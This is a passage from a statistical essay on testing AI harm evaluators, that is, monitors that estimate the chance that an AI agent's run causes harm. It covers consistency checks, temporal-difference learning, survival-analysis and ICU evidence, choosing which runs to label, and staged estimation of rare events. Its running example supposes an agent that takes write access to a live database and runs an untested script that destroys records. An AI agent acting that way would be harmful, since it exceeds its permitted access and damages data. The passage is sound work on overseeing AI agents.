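A tester can also report how much the estimates move. The table shows how much each evaluator's estimates move before the outcome, what share this is of the total movement implied by its starting estimate p, which is p(1 − p), and how often its last estimate ranks a harmful run above a harmless one. It also adds an evaluator that gives the right set of numbers but bases them on whether certain row counts in the log are odd or even, which has nothing to do with harm.

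| Evaluator | Movement before the outcome | Share of expected total | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.0116 | 13% | 81% |
| Doubled | 0.0464 | 29% | 81% |
| Ignores one path to harm | 0.0011 | 2% | 74% |
| Forecasts deletions | 0.0200 | 10% | 46% |
| Uses odd and even row counts | 0.0116 | 13% | 50% |
| Always 0.10 or always 0.40 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

Reporting how much each evaluator's estimates move is enough to identify the constant evaluators, but it is otherwise a poor guide to quality. The estimates based on row counts move exactly as much as the correct ones. The doubled evaluator appears more than twice as informative as the correct one by this measure, although both have the same information. A developer who rewarded movement would therefore encourage exaggeration.

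A more useful test is whether the estimate changes for the right reasons. *FESTA* (2025) does something similar for models that process more than text. One of its checks changes the input in ways that should leave the answer the same, and another changes it so that the answer should reverse. Passing both is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be ideal. For the database agent, the tester could change the log so that the agent connects to the live database instead of the copy, and check that the estimate rises. Adding an irrelevant row to a file should leave the estimate the same. These edits would expose the evaluator that uses row counts and the one that forecasts deletions. The tester does not need to know outcomes but has to know which changes matter. The edits also can't show whether the estimate rose by the right amount, so the doubled evaluator would pass.

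### Which checks reveal which errors

In the table below, "revealed" means that enough data will expose the error if the policy stays fixed and, for checks that require it, the estimates move before the outcome. "Sometimes" means that detection depends on the form of the error, or on whether the tester asks the right question or makes the right edit. The last column covers total movement, edited logs and states where the answer is certain.

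| Error | Drift in real runs | Related questions at one moment | Movement, edits and clear cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving only halfway to the new estimate | Revealed | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Over-reaction or under-reaction | Revealed | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Forgetting earlier evidence | Revealed | Never | Sometimes |
| Wrong belief about the agent's next choice | Revealed | Never | Never |
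| Contradictory answers to related questions | Sometimes | Revealed | Sometimes |
| Blind spot that the evaluator corrects during the run | Revealed | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Blind spot that lasts until the end | Never | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Ignored path to harm | Never | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Consistent use of a proxy for harm | Never | Never | Sometimes |
| Estimates driven by an irrelevant detail | Never | Never | Sometimes |
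| Constant estimate, right on average | Never | Sometimes | Revealed |
| Constant estimate, wrong on average | Never | Sometimes | Revealed |
| Every harm estimate doubled | Never | Sometimes | Never |

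## Combining consistency checks with a small number of outcomes

The doubled evaluator, which gives twice the true probability of harm in every state, shows no drift however many runs the tester collects. A few dozen real outcomes can reveal the error, and consistency checks help the tester decide which outcomes to collect.

### The bias of an early estimate

As Sutton pointed out, the TD errors of a run add up to the error of its first prediction. Averaging over runs, and separating the final link from the earlier revisions, gives

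average (outcome − first estimate) = accumulated average drift + average (outcome − last estimate)

The left side is the bias of the first estimate, counted as positive when the estimate is too low. The last term is the average error at the final link. The equation also holds for any later state if the averages cover only the runs that pass through it. Here it is for four of the evaluators from earlier sections:

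| Evaluator | State | True probability minus estimate | Accumulated drift | Average error at the final link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubled | Start | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Wrong about how often the agent goes live | Start | +0.064 | +0.064 | 0 |
| Halfway | B | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Forgetful | B | 0 | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The forgetful evaluator's estimate at B is right, but two later errors of 0.08 cancel. To guarantee that an estimate is accurate, a tester therefore needs a limit on the size of the errors, whatever their sign:

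|error at s| ≤ E[sum of |drift| over the remaining steps | s] + E[|error of the last estimate| | s]

If the drift never exceeds d and n steps remain before the last estimate, the first term is at most n × d. A drift of 0.001 per step can therefore add up to an error of 0.10 over 100 steps, as large as the risk in the database example. For harm that occurs once in 20,000 runs, the drift would have to stay below half a millionth per step to keep the accumulated error over 100 steps below the risk.

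Drifts this small are hard to detect one step at a time. Suppose the movement in the database example were spread evenly over 100 steps and an evaluator added a drift of 0.001 at each. With 50 runs, the drift at any one step would be about two-thirds of a standard error, but the difference between the first and last estimates would average 0.10, which is more than six standard errors. A tester should compare estimates that are far apart as well as neighbouring ones.

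### Outcomes that arrive sooner

If there is almost no drift, an early estimate can be badly wrong only if the late estimates are wrong too. Late estimates are easier to check because the outcome follows soon after.

Suppose the forecaster in Dawid's parole example updates the 24-month forecast every month. In a single month, a tester could follow 24 groups of prisoners: one just released, one released a month ago, and so on up to 23 months ago. Together, the groups let the tester compare each monthly estimate with the next, and the last estimate with the outcome. If a prisoner commits a violent act during the month, the new estimate for that prisoner is set to 1. The tester must assume that people released today will behave in their last month as the oldest group does now. With AI agents, this assumption fails if the developer has changed the model in the meantime.

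Engineers use the same idea to train predictors of machine failure. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a temporal-difference (TD) method that learns from fragments of sensor records, even when nobody knows which machine a fragment came from or how that machine failed. In a simulation and on a NASA benchmark, the method predicted failures better than the same network trained on complete records, especially when complete records were scarce.

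### Which runs to label

Checking whether a run ended in harm may require an audit of the database, so the tester may be able to label only 50 runs. If the tester picks them at random, we would expect five losses, while the doubled starting estimate of 0.20 implies ten. If that estimate were right, the standard error would be √(0.20 × 0.80 / 50) = 0.057. The gap of 0.10 between the expected loss rate and the estimate is about 1.8 standard errors, which is not quite enough to reject the estimate at the 5% level.

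Suppose the tester labels 50 runs that reached B2. We would expect 14 losses, while the doubled estimate of 0.56 implies 28. The gap in the loss rate is 0.28, or about 4 standard errors of 0.070 each.

Only a quarter of runs reach B2, so the tester needs about 200 runs to find 50 that do. Labelling the other 150 would add little. With all 200 labelled, the outcomes differ from the starting estimate by about 3.5 standard errors and from the last estimates by about 4.2. Choosing runs by their estimates doesn't bias the comparison, as long as the tester chooses before learning the outcomes.

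The tester can also use the labels to correct earlier estimates. Replacing 0.56 with 0.28 at B2 and averaging backwards lowers the estimate at B from 0.36 to 0.22 and the estimate at the start from 0.20 to 0.13. The remaining error of 0.03 at the start comes from A2 and B1, which the tester hasn't checked.

Labelling only B2 also misses any danger that the evaluator fails to recognise. When a configuration error marks the live database as a copy, the evaluator gives an estimate of 0 or 0.04 at the last state, so a tester who labels only the runs with high estimates will never look at these runs. The tester should therefore also label some runs that seem safe.

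To measure the average error at the final link as precisely as possible, the tester should give each group labels in proportion to its number of runs times the standard deviation of its outcomes. If the tester takes the standard deviations from the doubled estimates, 22 of the 50 labels go to B2, 16 to B1, 12 to A2 and none to A1. But A1 gets none only because the evaluator claims that harm is impossible there, and the tester should check that claim. A few labels can't check it well, because even after ten runs at A1 without a loss, the 95% upper limit on the risk there is 26%, which would add 0.065 to the risk at the start.

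This is a serious limitation when harm is rare, because most runs will look safe. If harm can occur in those runs without warning, supporting a limit of 1 in 20,000 still requires 60,000 harmless runs, even after labelling a few runs that look dangerous.

### Why consistency can save outcomes

Consistency can also reduce the number of outcomes needed to train an evaluator. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) explains this with a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Every version links to the same checkout page, where a small fraction of visitors complete the purchase. The direct method rates each version by the share of its own visitors who buy. TD learning multiplies the version's click rate by the purchase rate at the checkout, which it estimates from the visitors to all 100 versions.

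Suppose each version has 1,000 visitors, 5% of them click, and 10% of those buy. The direct method uses only about five purchases per version. TD learning uses about 50 clicks per version and a purchase rate based on 5,000 people, so its mean squared error is about a tenth as large.

Cheikhi and Russo prove that, with enough data, the ratio of the two mean squared errors equals what they call the *inverse trajectory pooling coefficient*. For a state s, this coefficient is a weighted average over s and every other state that a run from s can visit. The quantity averaged is the share of visits to each state that come from runs that passed through s. States get more weight if runs from s visit them often or if much of the uncertainty arises there. In the shop, a version's own share is 1 and the checkout's share is 1/100, and the weighted average is about 0.10.

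One of their simulations used 2,000 runs, each passing through about 120 layers of five states. TD learning's mean squared error was about five times smaller than the direct method's. For the difference in value between two starting states, it was up to 100 times smaller, because runs that reach a common state share the same estimate from there on, and any error in that estimate cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. This is encouraging for an operator who only needs to know which of two actions is safer.

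When runs from different starting states never meet before the outcome, the coefficient is 1 and TD learning saves nothing. This happens in the database example, where runs through A and B share no later states. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, reach a similar conclusion for TD learning that keeps updating as new data arrive. In the long run, its variance is never higher than the direct method's, but the two can be equal, for example if every run from a state leads to the same next state.

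The saving also depends on the assumption that visitors who reach the checkout are equally likely to buy, whichever version of the web page they saw. If one version attracts serious buyers and another attracts people who click by mistake, TD learning will overrate the second version. The shop can avoid this by treating "checkout after version 1" and "checkout after version 2" as different states, but then the runs no longer share a state and the saving disappears. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how to balance the bias against the saving. An AI agent's full log is almost never the same twice, so a harm evaluator benefits only if it treats some different logs as alike, and it will be biased if those logs differ in a way that affects the probability of harm.

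### Evidence from survival analysis and intensive care

*Survival analysis* is the statistical study of the time until an event such as death. Its data are often incomplete because a study can end before the event has happened to everyone. In *Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis*, Maystre and Russo (2022) train a survival model to satisfy the condition that the chance of surviving k steps from one state equals the average chance of surviving k − 1 steps from the next. This condition is the martingale property for survival to a fixed deadline.

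The first test used simulated treatments, with ten patients for each. A treatment made patients either healthy, with a 2% risk of the event at each step, or sick, with a 4% risk. Observation stopped after five steps, so only about one patient in each group of ten had the event. The standard method, which trains on the observed outcomes from every state, did not get better at ranking treatments as more were added. The consistent method did, because data from every treatment helped it learn the risks of being healthy or sick.

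The results on other data were mixed. For 312 patients with a rare liver disease, whose records contained 12 changing measurements, the consistent method produced a better model than the standard one. On simulated random walks, it matched the standard method's performance with roughly a quarter of the data. For 467 patients with HIV, whose records had only one changing measurement, it did about as well as, or slightly better than, a model that used only each patient's first visit. Maystre and Russo point out that if a model is too simple to represent the true probabilities, its most consistent version may not be its most accurate.

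Later studies extend the method to larger models and irregular data. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (Vargas Vieyra and Frossard, 2024) takes the next estimate from a slowly updated copy of the network and reports better results than other methods on datasets with long sequences. *Temporally consistent survival prediction for non-uniform longitudinal data* (Fah, Greiner and Dixon, 2026) allows for varying gaps between measurements and tests its method on six datasets. On the three with long sequences, the method had the best time-averaged Brier score but ranked cases about as well as its competitors. On the three with short sequences, it ranked cases best, but its Brier scores were mixed.

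The largest of these studies predicts deaths in intensive care. Frost, Li and Harris (2024), in *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, trained and tested networks on data from 65,050 patients at a hospital in Boston, then tested them again on 21,447 patients in Salzburg. Five groups of networks learned from observed deaths within 1, 3, 7, 14 or 28 days. The TD network learned from its own estimate at least 24 hours later, and from the outcome only at the end of a stay. The table shows how often each network ranked a patient who died within the given period above one who didn't:

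| Deaths within | Boston, best direct network | Boston, TD | Salzburg, best direct network | Salzburg, TD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 90.1% | 87.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% |
| 7 days | 82.1% | 83.2% | 74.1% | 79.7% |
| 28 days | 80.1% | 83.9% | 69.2% | 78.8% |

TD learning did better over longer periods, particularly at the hospital that had supplied no training data. The direct networks' results also support collecting early outcomes. In Boston, the direct networks trained on deaths within three days ranked 28-day deaths slightly better than those trained on 28-day deaths (80.1% against 79.6%).

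However, this study provides little evidence about scarce outcomes, since about 12% of the stays in the Boston data ended in death and Frost and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data. They also measured only ranking, so the study doesn't show that TD learning improves calibration.

### Substitutes for real outcomes

If even late outcomes are too rare or too harmful to collect, a tester can use a substitute. But the error in an estimate with no drift equals the average error of the estimates that follow it, so any bias in the substitute passes back to the earlier estimates. In the standard error bound that Pan and Schölkopf discuss, an error passed back over k steps is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is the discount. A harm estimate has no discount, so the error does not shrink as it passes back. The next table shows what happens in the database example when each substitute goes wrong,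 even though no row has any drift.

| What the tester uses | What goes wrong | B2 | B | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real outcomes | Nothing | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Simulated continuations from B2 | The simulated backup saves half the records that would really be lost | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.065 |
| Expert judgement | The experts overlook the overwriting script | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Near misses | The tester assumes that a quarter of losses are permanent, when half are | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
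| Halts by the guard, counted as losses | Most of the halted runs would have ended safely | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Stages | The tester counts only losses that pass through B2 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

*Simulated continuations* require the simulator to behave like the real system, and the agent to behave the same way in both. Running more continuations doesn't correct a bias. Going from 50 continuations to 5,000 reduces the standard error of the 0.14 estimate at B2 from about 0.05 to about 0.005, but the estimate is still half the true value. Starting from a late state helps, because the simulator then has to be right only about the last part of the run. If a language model generates the ending without a simulator, the tester gets the model's own estimate and no independent evidence about the database.

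*Expert judgement* requires experts whose estimates are calibrated at late states. Judging the risk there is easier than at the start, since an expert at B2 can read the script and check whether a backup exists. The expert should not see the evaluator's estimate first, or both estimates may share the same error.

The tester should ask experts to label the outcomes of whole runs, because labels for whether single actions were correct can't replace them. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves its arm while holding nothing. If the people it learned from opened and closed the gripper at random during such moves, its predictions for the gripper will be uncertain, but this doesn't affect whether it completes the task.

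*Near misses* are more common than harm, so counting them too can make the estimate more precise. If a backup reverses half of all losses, as in the earlier example, we would expect 28 losses of any kind among 50 runs at B2 but only 14 permanent ones. Halving the overall loss rate gives an estimate of 0.28 with a standard error of about 0.035, compared with 0.063 from counting permanent losses alone. But the tester has to know what share of losses are permanent, and that share has to be the same in every state where the tester uses it. Yan and colleagues describe the same problem in engineering, where a badly chosen index of a machine's health can bias predictions of its remaining life even if the rest of the model is sound.

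### Splitting a rare event into stages

A tester can also estimate the probability of a rare event by multiplying the probabilities of the stages that lead to it. Suppose harm occurs only if the agent gains write access to the live database (1 run in 20), then runs an untested script (1 in 25 of those runs), and the script destroys records that have no backup (1 in 40 of those). The estimated probability of harm is then 1 in 20,000 per run.

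The tester runs the agent 1,000 times from the start, then 1,000 times from saved states in which it has write access, then 1,000 times from saved states in which it has run the script. If the runs are independent, the product of the three estimated probabilities has a standard error of about 29% of its value. Reaching the same precision would take about 244,000 complete runs. In practice the staged estimate will be less precise, because the first 1,000 runs yield only about 50 states with write access, and the next 1,000 runs all have to start from those.

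The method assumes that every route to harm goes through all the stages. If the agent can also destroy records without running a script, and does so in 1 run in 10,000, the true risk is 3 in 20,000, three times the estimate. The later stages must also start from states that the agent really reaches, in the right proportions. If the tester builds the states by hand, they may leave out what made the agent reach them, such as a habit of ignoring warnings, which may also make the last stage more dangerous. An error in the last stage affects the estimates for all the stages before it. If the tester thinks the script destroys unprotected records 1 time in 20 instead of 1 in 40, every earlier estimate doubles, as with the doubled evaluator.

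### Correcting a substitute with a few real outcomes

A tester doesn't have to choose between a few real outcomes and many substitutes. Suppose experts judge several thousand runs, and the tester finds out what really happened in a random 50 of them. The tester can then estimate the risk as

average outcome in the 50 runs − λ × (average judgement in the 50 runs − average judgement in all runs)

Here λ is a number that sets the size of the correction. If the experts judged the 50 runs to be more dangerous than usual, the formula lowers the estimate to allow for the unlucky sample. If the experts always exaggerate, the exaggeration appears in both averages and cancels. Statisticians call this technique a *control variate*, and Pan and Schölkopf use it to reduce the variance of value estimates. With the best λ, the correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the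 correlation between the substitute and the real outcome.

A substitute with a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome would make 50 outcomes as useful as about 139. Predictions of harm are unlikely to correlate that strongly. Even the correct last estimates in the database example explain only 13% of the variation in outcomes, so they would make 50 outcomes as useful as about 57. If half of all losses are temporary, a count of losses of any kind would help more, making 50 audited runs as useful as about 90.
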